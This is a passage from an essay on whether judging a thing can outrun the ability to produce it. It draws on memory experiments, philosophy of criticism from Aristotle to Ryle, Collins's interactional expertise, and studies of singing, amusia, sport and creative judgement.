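Tulving's explanation is that people remember a word as they understood it when they studied it. "Whisky" makes people think of water as a drink, while "lake" makes them think of it as something to swim in. A cue helps if it matches what they stored, so even the word itself may be a poor cue if it brings a different meaning to mind. The results for individual words fit this idea only loosely. People recognised "queen" and "stupid" more than half the time but never recognised "cold", "light" or "water", although at least 13 people had written each of these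 down.

Hannon and Craik tested whether the match in meaning explained the difference. People studied each target with a word that was either similar or opposite to it, and later wrote words in response to a prompt that was also either similar or opposite. For instance, they might study "woman" with "milkmaid" and later write it in response to "female" or "man". Recognition was 46% when both words were similar to the target and 53% when both were opposites, but it fell to 32% when an opposite at study was followed by a similar prompt. A similar word followed by an opposite prompt also gave 46%, which their hypothesis did not predict. The match in meaning seems to matter, along with something else, perhaps how richly people had thought about the word at study.

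Supporters of generation-recognition theory answered Tulving and Thomson by proposing that "water" has several nodes, one for each shade of meaning. A person may tag the node for the drink when she studies the word, then reach the node for the lake in the recognition test. She finds no tag there, but she will find one if "whisky" later leads her to the node for the drink.

In 1978, Muter tested this idea with general knowledge instead of a list. In the experiment, 54 students saw 32 surnames and were asked to circle those that belonged to someone famous before 1950. They then tried to complete famous names from clues, such as "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*: James Fenimore". They had failed to circle 53.4% of the surnames they later supplied. Caution in circling names does not explain this, because the students circled 78 names that were not on Muter's list of famous people and gave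 only 37 wrong names in the recall test.

Muter's 1984 experiment compared common surnames, such as Cooper, with nearly unique ones, such as Kierkegaard. Most people know of several Coopers, so the bare name may bring the wrong one to mind, whereas anyone who knows of a Kierkegaard probably knows of only one. The 24 students failed to recognise about 35% of the common names they recalled, but only 1.4% of the unique ones. They recognised almost the same share of each group overall (46% and 47%), so the unique names were not easier to recognise. As Muter says, the result fits the theory with several nodes well. Tulving could reply that the clue overlaps differently with what people have stored about each type of name, but that would not explain why common and unique names differ.

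These results show people producing the right answer and then not accepting it, which the studies of children could not show. The parallel with ChatGPT's rejected sum is incomplete, because the people faced two different questions. In Tulving and Thomson's experiment, people who wrote "water" had been asked what "lake" brought to mind, and "water" was a good answer whether or not it had been on the list. They were later asked whether it had been on the list. Muter's students also faced two questions, and one included a clue that gave them more information.

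A more recent experiment removes much of this difference. The Psychonomic Society's *Fickle memory! Why can I recall a thing but not recognize it?* describes how Ozubko and colleagues (2021) had people study 24 words and then recall them, either freely or with cues such as "princess" for "king". As soon as someone produced a word, it appeared on the screen and they had to say whether it was from the list. People rejected correct words more often after recalling them with cues than after recalling them freely.

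They might have guessed because they knew they could reject their guesses afterwards. But when the researchers dropped the question about the list in a second experiment, people recalled about as many words as before. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain suggested that people remembered seeing the words they accepted, whereas the words they rejected had come to mind through association with the cue. On this reading, a person who rejects a correct word has produced it without knowing that it is right, and her "no" reasonably reflects how the word came to mind, even though the word was on the list.

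### Sensing that an answer exists

People can sometimes tell that a problem has an answer without finding it. In 1990 Bowers and colleagues gave people sets of three words, called triads, some of which were coherent, meaning that a fourth word was associated with all three. People had to judge whether each triad was coherent and, if they could, name the fourth word. *Personality, Stress, and Intuition*, which used 136 German triads, gives the examples of "goat, pass, green", which "mountain" connects, and "spoon, lion, ticket", which have no common associate. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016) explain in *Intuition and Insight* that people in such experiments can tell coherent triads from incoherent ones even when they cannot name the connecting word.

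A person might know the connecting word but not be sure enough to name it. *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process* reports a stricter check, in which 19 people judged triads while researchers scanned their brains. For each triad, people chose among three responses, so by guessing they would have picked each one a third of the time. One response was that the triad was coherent but they did not know the connecting word. They then had a second chance to show that they knew it, by completing the beginning of a word. Among triads for which they failed at this too, people still called coherent triads coherent more often than chance, but they did not call incoherent triads coherent more often than chance.

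The differences are averages over many triads, so someone's hunch about a particular triad can easily be wrong. The differences are also compatible with a single store of associations. "Goat", "pass" and "green" might each strengthen "mountain" slightly, enough to make the triad feel connected, while "sheep", "exam" and "grass" remained stronger as answers. Or people may notice that the three words seem related without any trace of "mountain". Either way, people are judging whether an answer exists, which is a different task from judging whether a proposed answer is right.

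### The letter that readers do not know

The lowercase g in many books has a closed loop below the line instead of the open hook that most people write. Wong, Wadee and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil's in the g-Tails*, call it the looptail g and found that skilled readers know surprisingly little about its shape, although they see it constantly. Kluger (2018) reports in *Almost Nobody Can Write This Letter of the Alphabet Correctly* that the researchers examined 100 books of each type and found it in 74% of children's picture books, 89% of children's chapter books and 97% of books for adults.

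The researchers first asked 38 adults which letters have two lowercase forms in print. Only two people named g, and only one of them could draw the looptail form correctly. Twenty-two named a, which also has two printed forms, and all 22 could draw both. The researchers then had 16 other people read a paragraph silently, saying aloud every word that contained a g. All 14 g's were looptails. Immediately afterwards, they asked the readers to draw the g they had just seen. Half drew the form with an open hook, and only one of the others drew the looptail accurately.

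In the last experiment, 25 people looked at four versions of the looptail g, only one of which was correct. Seven chose the correct one, close to the six or so expected from guessing. Fourteen chose the same wrong version, with the lower half reversed. If people knew the right shape faintly and needed only to see it, we would expect more of them to choose it. Instead, they tended to prefer a particular wrong shape, even with the right one beside it.

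Yet these people recognise the letter whenever they read. "Recognise" covers at least two abilities here. To read "dog", a person has to tell g from the other 25 letters, and she can do that without knowing which way the lower loop faces, because no other letter looks like a backwards g. She does need to know the direction to pick the correct g from the four versions. Wong and colleagues suggest that readers who never write a letter learn only the features that distinguish it from other letters. Neuroscience News' *A Letter of the Alphabet We Can Read But Not Write?* quotes Michael McCloskey, the senior researcher, who thinks we learn most letter shapes partly by having to write them at school.

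The printed letter a complicates this explanation. Many people don't write it by hand either, but those who thought of it had no trouble drawing it. Its shape is simpler, as Kluger notes, and this may matter as much as writing practice. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to teach people new, equally complex letters and let them write only some of them.

### When checking is easier than finding

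In the memory experiments, the right answer depends on what was on a list or in an encyclopedia, and the person either has some memory trace of it or doesn't. For other problems, even someone who had no idea what the answer was can check it by reasoning or by trying it out. Whether checking an answer is easier than finding it depends on the problem.

A password is the extreme case. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters, but typing one in shows immediately whether it works. A well-designed website stores the result of a calculation on the password, rather than the password itself, and the calculation is quick to do but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the website repeats the calculation on what they typed and compares the results. It can therefore verify the password reliably but has no practical way of producing it.

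Jigsaws are similar. Finding the piece that fills a gap may mean trying dozens, while checking a piece takes a second. The check is a little less reliable, because a wrong piece can seem to fit in a large area of blue sky. In arithmetic, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes 24 attempts if one divides by each prime number in turn, but confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication.

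A mathematical proof can take years to find and an afternoon to check. A proof written out in full breaks the question into small steps, so the reader only has to see whether each step follows from earlier ones, without knowing how anyone thought of it. If the author skips steps, the reader has to fill them in, and checking starts to require the same skill as finding.

In some tasks, judging an answer is hardly different from producing one. To check whether 89,541 − 9,374 is 80,167, most people would redo the subtraction or add 9,374 to 80,167, which is about as much work. We should expect little gap on such problems, and a larger one when the task is to change a number in a sum so that it reaches a given total. The model Alpaca-30B did judge answers to the second kind of problem much better than it produced them, which would be unsurprising in a person too.

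Checking can also be harder than producing, because it is easier to write a long argument that contains a mistake than to find the mistake in someone else's. To approve an argument with 100 steps, a reader has to be satisfied with every one, since a flaw in any of them may ruin the conclusion. Even if she wrongly doubts a sound step only 1% of the time, she will raise at least one false objection to a perfect argument about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). If she becomes more lenient to avoid this, she will miss more real mistakes. Her task is like the search through 1,000 candidates, except that she is looking for a flaw and does not know whether there is one.

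People can also miss errors in their own arguments because they still hold the false beliefs that led to them. Someone who believes that every continuous curve has a slope at almost every point may use this claim in step 40 of a 100-step argument, and it will still seem true to her when she rereads it. More time may not help. A reader who knows of a counterexample could reject the argument in a minute, even if he could not have written the other 99 steps.

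## Critics who cannot do what they judge

Someone who rejects a proof he could not have written is a critic of something that is either right or wrong. Other critics judge meals, plays and dances, whose quality can't be settled by calculation. People have long asked whether these critics need to be able to cook, write or dance, and two of the earliest answers are that people who use a thing are better judges of it than those who make it.

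### The user as judge

In *Politics*, Aristotle considers whether ordinary citizens should hold power when each of them knows less about government than experts do. Part of his answer is that in some arts the maker is not the only or the best judge. The head of a household judges a house better than the builder, a steersman judges a tiller better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

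Plato goes further in *The Republic*, where he argues that the person who uses a thing knows more about its quality than the person who makes it. The flute-player knows which flutes play well and tells the flute-maker what to make. The maker has to take the player's word for it, so he has only a correct belief about which flutes are good. Similarly, the horseman knows the right form for a bit and reins, while the leather and brass workers who make them do not.

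The user of each of these objects learns whether it is any good by using it. The flute-player and the steersman are also skilled practitioners, though not of the maker's craft, while Aristotle's guest only has to eat the meal to judge it.

A user's judgement has limits, however. The householder notices that the bedroom is cold but is less likely than the builder to know that a beam will rot in ten years. Aristotle limits his claim to arts whose products outsiders understand.

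Samuel Johnson used a similar example in 1763. Boswell recalls in *Life of Johnson* that he and two friends had written a pamphlet attacking *Elvira*, a tragedy by David Mallet. One friend, Dempster, later felt they hardly had the right, since neither he nor Boswell could write a tragedy nearly as good. Johnson disagreed. "You may scold a carpenter who has made you a bad table," he said, even if you cannot make one, because making tables is not your trade.

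This answers Dempster's worry about whether they had the right to complain, but it doesn't show that they could tell a good tragedy from a bad one. A customer can find out that a table wobbles by leaning on it, but there is no such simple test for a tragedy.

### Hume's true critic

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), describes a trustworthy critic of art as someone with good sense, delicate taste, practice, experience comparing works, and no prejudice.

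Hume defines delicacy as the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. He illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large barrel. One thinks the wine is good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other thinks it is good except for a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

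Hume's list of a good critic's qualities does not include skill in making art, unless "practice" covers it. He recommends "practice in a particular art" along with frequent contemplation of a kind of beauty, and the first phrase could refer to painting or writing. But he goes on to describe only looking and reading. The critic should study a work more than once, in different lights, and compare it with others. Hume adds that practice improves people's judgement of works just as it improves their skill in making them. On the most natural reading, people become better judges by judging, and a good critic of painting need not have painted.

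Hume admits that it is hard to tell true critics from pretenders. If nobody had emptied the barrel, he says, the two men's taste would have been just as fine, but they would have struggled to convince anyone. This is a particular problem for critics who cannot do what they judge. An art critic who doesn't paint, for example, has no paintings of her own to show people, only her verdicts.

### Ryle's argument that a critic needs some competence

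Gilbert Ryle argues that critics need some skill in the practice they judge. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he writes that a competent critic of prose, experiments or embroidery "must at least know how to write, experiment or sew".

His main target is the belief that intelligent behaviour is the outward effect of hidden mental events. If that were so, understanding a chess player would mean guessing what goes on in her mind behind the moves. Ryle thinks that we understand her by using our own knowledge of chess. His argument runs roughly as follows:

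1. To do something skilfully is to apply standards while doing it. Someone who ties a knot well is on the alert for mistakes.
2. To follow another person's performance with understanding is to apply the same standards to it.
3. So performing and understanding are two uses of the same practical knowledge. A person who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses this knowledge when she ties one, but also when she teaches it or spots what went wrong in someone else's.
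4. Anyone with this practical knowledge has some competence in the practice.
5. Therefore a competent critic has some competence in the practice she judges.

Ryle points out that a spectator who can't play chess sees the pieces move but can't tell clever moves from stupid ones. Similarly, someone who can neither read nor speak Swedish can't understand it, and even misunderstanding a Russian sentence takes some knowledge of Russian.

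Ryle adds two qualifications. The critic can be much less competent than the performer, so a good drama critic may be a mediocre actor or playwright. People who can judge may also be unable to put their criticisms into words. A well-trained sailor boy can see that someone has tied a knot badly, but he probably can't describe how to tie it. Ryle also sees nothing paradoxical in a person who is bad at practising what he is good at preaching. He says some literary critics have laid down admirable rules of style in terrible prose.

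Ryle would therefore accept the first premise of the allowance argument, that people often judge well what they cannot produce, only if "cannot produce" means "cannot produce well". He and Chomsky both hold that judging and producing rely on the same knowledge.

The fourth step is the weak point, because a person can know the standards without being able to meet them. Suppose someone reliably spots bad clove hitches but has never tied one. If spotting them counts as competence, Ryle's conclusion is true by definition, since anyone who criticises well is then competent. If competence requires being able to tie at least a poor clove hitch, the conclusion is more interesting, but Ryle has to show that nobody learns the standards without that ability.

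His chess example can't show this, because anyone who knows enough chess to follow a game can also play, if only by telling someone else where to move the pieces. In dancing or cooking, a person's body or lack of training may get in the way. Even his language example has an exception in Lenneberg's boy, who understood speech but could not speak.

Whether Ryle is right about a particular critic depends on what she judges and on how we describe the practice.

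A food critic who has never cooked can tell that the fish is dry, as Aristotle's guest can. But she is judging the dish, and Ryle is writing about judging a performance. To say whether the cook did well with poor fish, or at which stage the sauce went wrong, she has to know something about cooking. She might be able to learn this without cooking herself.

Ryle can account for a football coach who played badly, because he requires a judge to have only some competence in the activity. A coach who never played at all is harder to explain. But part of football is deciding when to pass and whom to mark, and she can make these decisions from the touchline. Ryle similarly says that a commentator on Plato who can appreciate the force of an argument can do part of what Plato could do. Measurement is needed to find out whether coaches who have played judge better.

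Ryle requires a critic to be competent in performances "of that kind" but doesn't explain how broad a kind should be. An editor who has never written a novel still writes letters and reports, and may write better sentences than her authors. She meets Ryle's condition if the kind is writing prose but not if it is writing novels, yet she may be an excellent judge of when a 400-page story drags. If we define the kind broadly enough, nearly every critic qualifies.

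A paralysed former dancer can't perform a single step, but she notices a late turn as quickly as she did before her accident. If knowing how to dance means being able to dance now, she is a counterexample to Ryle. It seems more natural to say that she still knows how to dance but her body prevents her, which is the distinction between competence and performance. On this reading she supports Ryle, since she learned her standards by dancing. Someone paralysed from birth who had spent 30 years among dancers would be a harder case for him.

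### Talking like an expert

In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2015) separate two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as building a detector or analysing its data. Interactional expertise is fluency in how people in the field talk about their work, which an outsider acquires through long conversation with them. Contributory experts normally have both, while sociologists who study scientists, some specialist journalists, and sports coaches who have never played have only interactional expertise. Collins and Evans think that someone who cannot dance but has interactional expertise in dancing could judge it as well as a dancer.

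Collins and Evans claim that someone can learn to understand a practice by talking about it, and that this understanding can be good enough to make technical judgements as well as practitioners do. They don't claim that talking is enough to learn the practice itself. Their strong interactional hypothesis, the boldest version of the claim, is that a person with only interactional expertise could in principle do as well as a contributory expert on any test that uses language alone. They call it a conjecture that may be wrong.

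Collins had himself in mind. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment, but he could argue with them.

For example, Collins could not have built the four-kilometre detectors of the LIGO project, but in 2000 he found a gap in an argument made by its director, Barry Barish. Barish argued that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level required, and that making the detector 100 times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the large detectors would need in order to have enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise, though he considered this a technical nuisance and not a fundamental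 obstacle.

### The imitation games

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with a version of the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, one a real member of the group and one pretending to be, and tries to tell them apart.

Collins, Evans and colleagues began with colour blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colours all their lives, so they should be able to pass as people with normal colour vision. People with normal vision seldom hear much about what being colour-blind is like, so they should be worse at pretending to be colour-blind. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reported that judges could not distinguish people well versed in a group's talk from people who also had the practical experience, but could pick out those who were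 not well versed.

Later games with blind people gave a similar result. Collins (2016) explains in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. He and Evans had expected their hypothesis to fail for blind people, and were surprised when it didn't. Testing both groups as pretenders makes it less likely that the successful players were just good at bluffing. But the questions also differed between the two games, and blind judges may have asked harder ones.

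These games test how well someone talks about a subject, which is not always the same as how well they judge it. A colour-blind man may discuss red and green convincingly but be unable to tell whether two scarves match.

In Collins's own test, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them by email. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was Collins's. Seven could not tell which was his, and two took him for the physicist. The organisers had excluded mathematical and personal questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Excluding those questions suits a hypothesis about language, but Collins would probably have failed some of them. The nine physicists would also have been just as unsure if the questions were too easy to distinguish one respondent from another.

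In 2015 Collins ran a more informative test with eight new questions, such as whether physicists could separate the overlapping signals of two identical pairs of neutron stars that merged a second apart. The nine respondents were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored the 72 answers in random order, from 1 ("Does not know GW physics") to 4 ("Knows GW physics"), so each person could score at most 32. The table shows the average total that each group of markers gave.

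| Who answered | Marked by four other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

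The physicists marked Collins almost as highly as they marked their colleagues, and well above the astronomers. So the questions could distinguish between respondents, and a general training in physics was not enough to answer them well. Collins is only one outsider, though, and an unusually dedicated one.

Collins's marking is closer to what a critic does. He put the physicists far above the astronomers and social scientists, as the specialists did. The social scientists who were new to the subject gave everyone about the same marks. Two physicists from other specialties, whom Collins asked later, also marked poorly, giving the four groups average totals of 22, 18, 18 and 18, in the order of the table. Collins remarks that recognising a right answer shows nearly as much understanding as providing one.

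However, Collins gave himself 28 and the physicists only 23. Vanity is an unlikely explanation, since four months had passed and he recognised only two of his own answers. One question was about the kinds of noise a detector would avoid if it were built underground. Collins thought the main benefit was protection from tiny changes in gravity as the wind altered the density of the air. That had been the accepted view when he was closest to the field, but physicists had since concluded that ripples in the ground mattered more. He still held the old view, which had led him to answer wrongly, so he marked down the physicists' correct answers.

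### Does the fluency depend on other people's practice?

One objection is that this kind of fluency depends on people who build detectors, since without them there would be no talk about detectors to learn. On this view, the critic's judgement still rests on practical skill, but the skill is other people's.

Collins and Evans accept most of this. They agree that a community can't develop or maintain its language without the practice, and they suggest that a person who lost touch with practitioners would gradually lose fluency. An example is Collins's mistake about underground detectors, which he made when he was going to at most about one of the physicists' meetings a year.

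Collins and Evans reply that what is true of the community need not be true of each member. They think an individual needs to spend time among people who practise, but doesn't need to practise herself. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins explains that lions live differently from us and, for example, don't sit on chairs. But he argues that if people raised a talking lion cub, it would learn to recognise chairs as it learned the language, even though its legs were the wrong shape for sitting. He and Evans also cite Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as severely disabled from birth but entirely fluent in speech.

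This is a good answer to Ryle if the facts support it, but the evidence is thin. Collins and Evans themselves call the account of Madeleine unreliable for this purpose, because Sacks was writing about something else. Ribeiro found that people who were more deeply immersed in practical work understood it better. Collins and Evans respond that such people probably also hear more talk about the work. That may be so, but they could respond the same way to almost any finding of this kind.

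They admit that the strong hypothesis is hard to test. If someone fails, researchers have to show that she had every chance to learn how people in the field talk. If she passes, they have to show that she learned only from that talk. Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), finds the distinction useful but says that Collins and Evans describe it vaguely and inconsistently.

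Reading about a field cannot replace spending time with the people who work in it. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves he believed he had detected. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Weber had lost so much credibility that others in the field ignored the paper, but an outsider could not have known this from the text. Nearly 20 years later, the paper passed a physics archive's automatic screening.

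### Four parts of a critic's judgement

Philosophers who disagree about critics often have different tasks in mind. A critic may detect a fault, rank one work above another, explain what makes a work good or bad, or prescribe what its maker should do. Someone can be good at one of these and poor at the rest.

Sancho's relatives tasted leather and iron in the wine but could not explain it until someone found the key in the cask. Ryle's sailor boy can detect a bad knot without being able to describe a good one. A proofreader may find every misprint in two novels without knowing which is better, and a judge may confidently rank two dances performed without mistakes.

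A critic can correctly identify a problem but be wrong about its cause or how to fix it. A guest says that the soup tastes dull and needs salt, but the cook tastes it and adds lemon. Collins could explain why the prototype did not settle the question of noise, but that did not enable him to design a quieter detector. He accepted that the decision was Barish's to make, and that Barish would have to answer for it.

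Li and colleagues tested only whether language models could tell if an answer was correct or which of two was better. A person or model that does well on such questions may still be unable to say what is wrong with an answer or how to improve it.

Ryle's requirement is least convincing for detecting faults, since nobody has to cook to notice that soup is too salty. It is more plausible for prescribing corrections. A coach who tells a dancer to start a turn earlier has to know what a dancer's body can do, whether the coach learned it by dancing or by talking to dancers. An editor can say that a scene drags without being able to write a better one, but an editor who supplies every replacement sentence has written the new scene.

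## Tests of judging and doing in singing, sport and creative work

Measurement can help show whether people can judge what they cannot do. Researchers have studied singing closely because a computer can calculate how far a sung note is from the one the singer was aiming for. They measure this distance in semitones (the step between neighbouring keys on a piano) or cents (hundredths of a semitone).

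### Singers who hear well but sing badly

Pfordresher and Brown (2007) tested whether people sing badly because they hear badly, as the common label "tone-deaf" implies. They had 79 students with no musical training listen to four-note sequences and sing them back. They classed the ten students who were more than a semitone off on average as poor-pitch singers.

The first 40 students also heard pairs of tones and said whether the two had the same pitch. Only six of the ten poor singers were in this group. One of the six did badly, but the other five heard the differences about as well as the good singers. Across the 40 students, the correlation between hearing and singing was −0.02. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no such relationship.)

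Some of the six may not have been poor singers. All six had imitated a man's voice, although five were women. When one of these women came back and imitated a woman's voice, she no longer counted as a poor singer.

In a second experiment, with 45 new students, Pfordresher and Brown chose notes around the pitch that each student found comfortable. Seven students still sang badly, missing the notes by 229 cents on average, against 30 cents for seven good singers. Asked which of two tones was higher, the poor singers were right 72% of the time and the good singers 79%. This difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with seven people in each group could easily miss a real one. Individual scores in both groups ranged from 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 100%. So at least one person sang accurately but did no better than chance at saying which tone was higher.

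Weak control of the voice doesn't seem to explain the poor singing either. When five of the poor singers slid their voices from low to high, they covered about the same range as three good singers. Pfordresher and Brown concluded that the fault lies in how poor singers convert a pitch they have heard into a movement of the voice.

In *Singing proficiency in the general population* (Dalla Bella, Giguère and Peretz, 2007), 15 people without musical training sang a familiar song slowly. Thirteen sang about as accurately as professionals, but the other two kept making mistakes. According to *Acquired and congenital disorders of sung performance* (Berkowska and Dalla Bella, 2009), these two scored 93% on a test of spotting errors in unfamiliar melodies, compared with 88% for a group of university students. They also knew that they sang out of tune.

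Hutchins and Peretz tested pitch matching without the singer's voice by building a touch-sensitive strip that plays a synthetic voice, with the pitch set by where the player presses. Someone who can find the right note on the strip but not with her voice must be able to hear it. *The Linked Dual Representation model of vocal perception and production* (Hutchins and Moreno, 2013) reports that nearly everyone did better on the strip. About 20% of people had trouble controlling their voices, and another 35% could match a recording of their own voice but not a synthetic one. Only 5% failed with both strip and voice, which suggests a problem with hearing. Finding a note on the strip is still a kind of producing, but the player has to judge by ear when to stop.

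### People who sing what they cannot hear

A few people have trouble perceiving music but do not sing poorly. Congenital amusia is a lifelong difficulty in perceiving music, especially pitch, that hearing loss or brain injury does not explain. Researchers diagnose it with listening tests, such as asking whether two short melodies are the same. Most people with amusia sing poorly, but Tillmann et al. (2023) note that some do not.

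In the best-known experiment, *Action–perception mismatch in tone-deafness* (Loui, Guenther and colleagues, 2008), people heard two tones, hummed them, and then said whether the second was higher or lower than the first. Those with amusia did no better than chance at saying which way the pitch had moved, but they hummed in the right direction about as often as people without amusia. Their humming was imprecise, so they would still have sounded out of tune.

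The researchers also measured the smallest pitch difference that three people from each group could judge or hum correctly. The first tone was at 500 hertz, where a semitone is about 30 hertz. The three with amusia needed a difference of about 36 hertz to say which tone was higher, but only about 12 hertz to hum in the right direction. For the three without amusia, both figures were between 2 and 3 hertz.

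This resembles ChatGPT's rejected sum more closely than most human cases do, because the person hums the right thing and seconds later can't describe it correctly. But she is describing the tones she heard, not checking her own humming, and her answers are guesses, so she doesn't consistently call a rising pair a falling one.

A later study by Loui, Alsop and Schlaug, from the same laboratory, also found the mismatch. Williamson, Liu and colleagues (2012) tried to repeat the result with 14 people with amusia in *Perception and action de-coupling in congenital amusia*, but only a minority were better at producing the change in pitch than at perceiving it, and more than half showed the reverse. The researchers also gave a listening test that did not require the labels "up" and "down". The choice of test affected the results of people with amusia but not those of people without it. Some of Loui's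 participants may therefore have heard changes in pitch that they could not label.

Singing a whole song is a harder test than humming two notes. Dalla Bella and colleagues asked 11 people with amusia to sing a familiar song. Hutchins and Moreno report that three of them sang the intervals, the steps between successive notes, as accurately as people without amusia. One of the three also did so without the words, although more than half of the group could then sing only a few notes.

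Berkowska and Dalla Bella describe the same experiment but class nine of the 11 as poor singers. They also counted people whose pitch was unstable, even if those people got the intervals right. On either count, most of the group sang badly. Those who sang the least accurate intervals were also the worst at hearing differences in pitch.

Speech gives the clearest case of accurate production with poor perception. Mandarin distinguishes words by tone, so a syllable can mean one thing with a level pitch and another with a falling pitch. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptual pitch deficits coexist with pitch production difficulties in music but not Mandarin speech*, tested eight amusic students who also had trouble hearing these tones. The amusic students scored 62.8% on listening tests, compared with 96.5% for students without amusia. Yet when they repeated Mandarin words, native speakers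 recognised their tones about 99% of the time.

The same eight students sang musical notes less accurately than the students without amusia, missing by 2.8 semitones on average against 1.9, so they had no general ability to produce pitches they could not hear. They had spoken Mandarin all their lives, and could say a word with its usual tone once they recognised it from its consonants and vowels. The separate syllables in the test were all real words, so the students may have relied on this habit instead of imitating the pitch.

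### A moderate link between hearing and singing

Pfordresher and Nolan (2019), in *Testing Convergence between Singing and Music Perception Accuracy Using Two Standardized Measures*, suspected that earlier studies, which found gaps in both directions, had exaggerated how separate hearing and singing are. Many had compared singing a melody with telling two tones apart, which requires no knowledge of melody. The samples were also small.

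Pfordresher and Nolan gave 100 students a standard singing test and a standard listening test. In the listening test, students had to say whether two melodies were the same and detect a note that did not belong to the melody's key. The researchers removed 14 students who could not say which of two tones was higher even when the tones were three semitones apart, reasoning that these students might have misunderstood the question. This is reasonable, but it may also have removed some of the worst listeners.

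Among the 86 students who remained, better listeners tended to be better singers. The correlation was 0.48 for the 59 without musical training. The table shows how many students fell below the researchers' cut-offs on each test.

| | Listening score in the normal range | Possible amusia |
|---|---|---|
| Singing in the normal range | 71 | 2 |
| Poor singing | 8 | 5 |

Five of the seven students with possible amusia sang poorly. If the two problems were unrelated, we would expect only about one student to have both. But only five of the 13 poor singers had possible amusia, so most poor singers heard well enough. The numbers are small, and the listening test is only a first screening for amusia. More students failed it than usual, perhaps because they were taking part for course credit and did not try very hard.

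Hutchins and Peretz had found a similar correlation of about 0.4 between matching a note on the strip and matching it by voice. With a correlation of this size, if both abilities follow a bell curve, about 37% of people who hear better than average will sing worse than average.

Hutchins and Moreno proposed the linked dual-representation model to explain why the abilities to judge and sing pitch are moderately correlated, even though some people are better at judging and others at singing. In this model, the brain encodes a sound in two ways. Listeners use a symbolic representation to name a note or decide that it is higher than another, and a motor representation to reproduce the sound with their voice. The motor representation draws on both the sound itself and the symbolic representation, but the symbolic representation does not draw on the motor one.

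The direct route would let someone with amusia hum a rising pair of notes without knowing that it rises. Better listeners tend to sing better because the two representations are linked. A person can also hear well but sing badly if something goes wrong in motor control.

Evidence from people without amusia supports the direct route. Trained singers who heard their own voices through headphones corrected for pitch changes too small for them to notice. In another study, training improved people's ability to hear small pitch differences but not to sing them. The second result fits less well, because better symbolic representations should help singing at least a little.

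The model is also hard to refute. Hutchins and Moreno allow the strength of each route to vary with the task and the listener's intentions, so the model could fit almost any correlation. Their most definite claim is that the link runs in one direction only. Even that is hard to refute, because singers hear their own voices, and singing practice could therefore improve their listening by the ordinary route.

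### Does playing a sport help people judge it?

In sport, researchers can compare people who have played with people who have only watched. In *Action Anticipation and Motor Resonance in Elite Basketball Players* (2008), Aglioti and colleagues showed films of free throws to professional players, to coaches and sports journalists, and to novices. They stopped each film partway through and asked whether the ball would go in. Players predicted the result earlier and more accurately than the other groups. Their advantage appeared before the ball had left the thrower's hands, so they seemed to be reading the thrower's body.

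The coaches and journalists had seen about as much basketball as the players, so watching alone does not account for the difference. They also talk about the game for a living and should have the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans describe, yet they did not match the players. The players, however, may have been quick to read movement before they trained, which may be part of why they became professionals. Predicting where a ball will go is also only part of what a coach does, and coaches might have beaten the players at explaining why a shot missed.

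In *Gymnastic Judges Benefit From Their Own Motor Experience as Gymnasts* (Pizzera, 2012), 58 judges rated videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could do the skill themselves rated it more accurately than those who could not. This comes close to testing Ryle's argument, since everyone in the study was a judge and only some could perform the skill. However, the judges who could perform it may also have spent more of their lives around gymnastics.

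To test whether doing improves judging, researchers have to teach people a movement without letting them watch it. Casile and Giese did this in *Nonvisual Motor Training Influences Biological Motion Perception* (2006), in which blindfolded volunteers learned an unusual upper-body movement from spoken instructions and touch. Afterwards they were better at recognising that movement in a display of moving dots, and those who performed it most accurately also recognised it best.

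So practising a movement can make people better at judging it. This fits Ryle's view, but an average difference between two groups cannot establish his stronger claim that nobody can judge an activity well without some ability to do it.

### Picking out one's best ideas

In *Discernment and Creativity*, Silvia (2008) tested whether people who have better ideas are also better at recognising them. He asked 226 students to come up with ideas for tasks such as finding unusual uses for a brick, and then to choose their best ones. Their choices tended to agree with the ratings of independent judges. The agreement was stronger among students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait linked to creativity. Silvia concluded that creative people both have better ideas and choose better among them.

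The judges' ratings are the standard here, so a student with excellent but unfashionable taste would appear to have poor judgement. The key at the bottom of the barrel proved Hume's two wine-tasters right, but there is no such independent evidence to check the student's taste against.

Other studies found that people choose badly. In *The Selection of Creative Ideas After Individual Idea Generation* (2010), Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe found that people prefer practical and desirable ideas to original ones. Participants chose more creative ideas when told to. Some of their apparent weakness in judging therefore came from looking for ideas that would work, while the researchers were looking for original ones.

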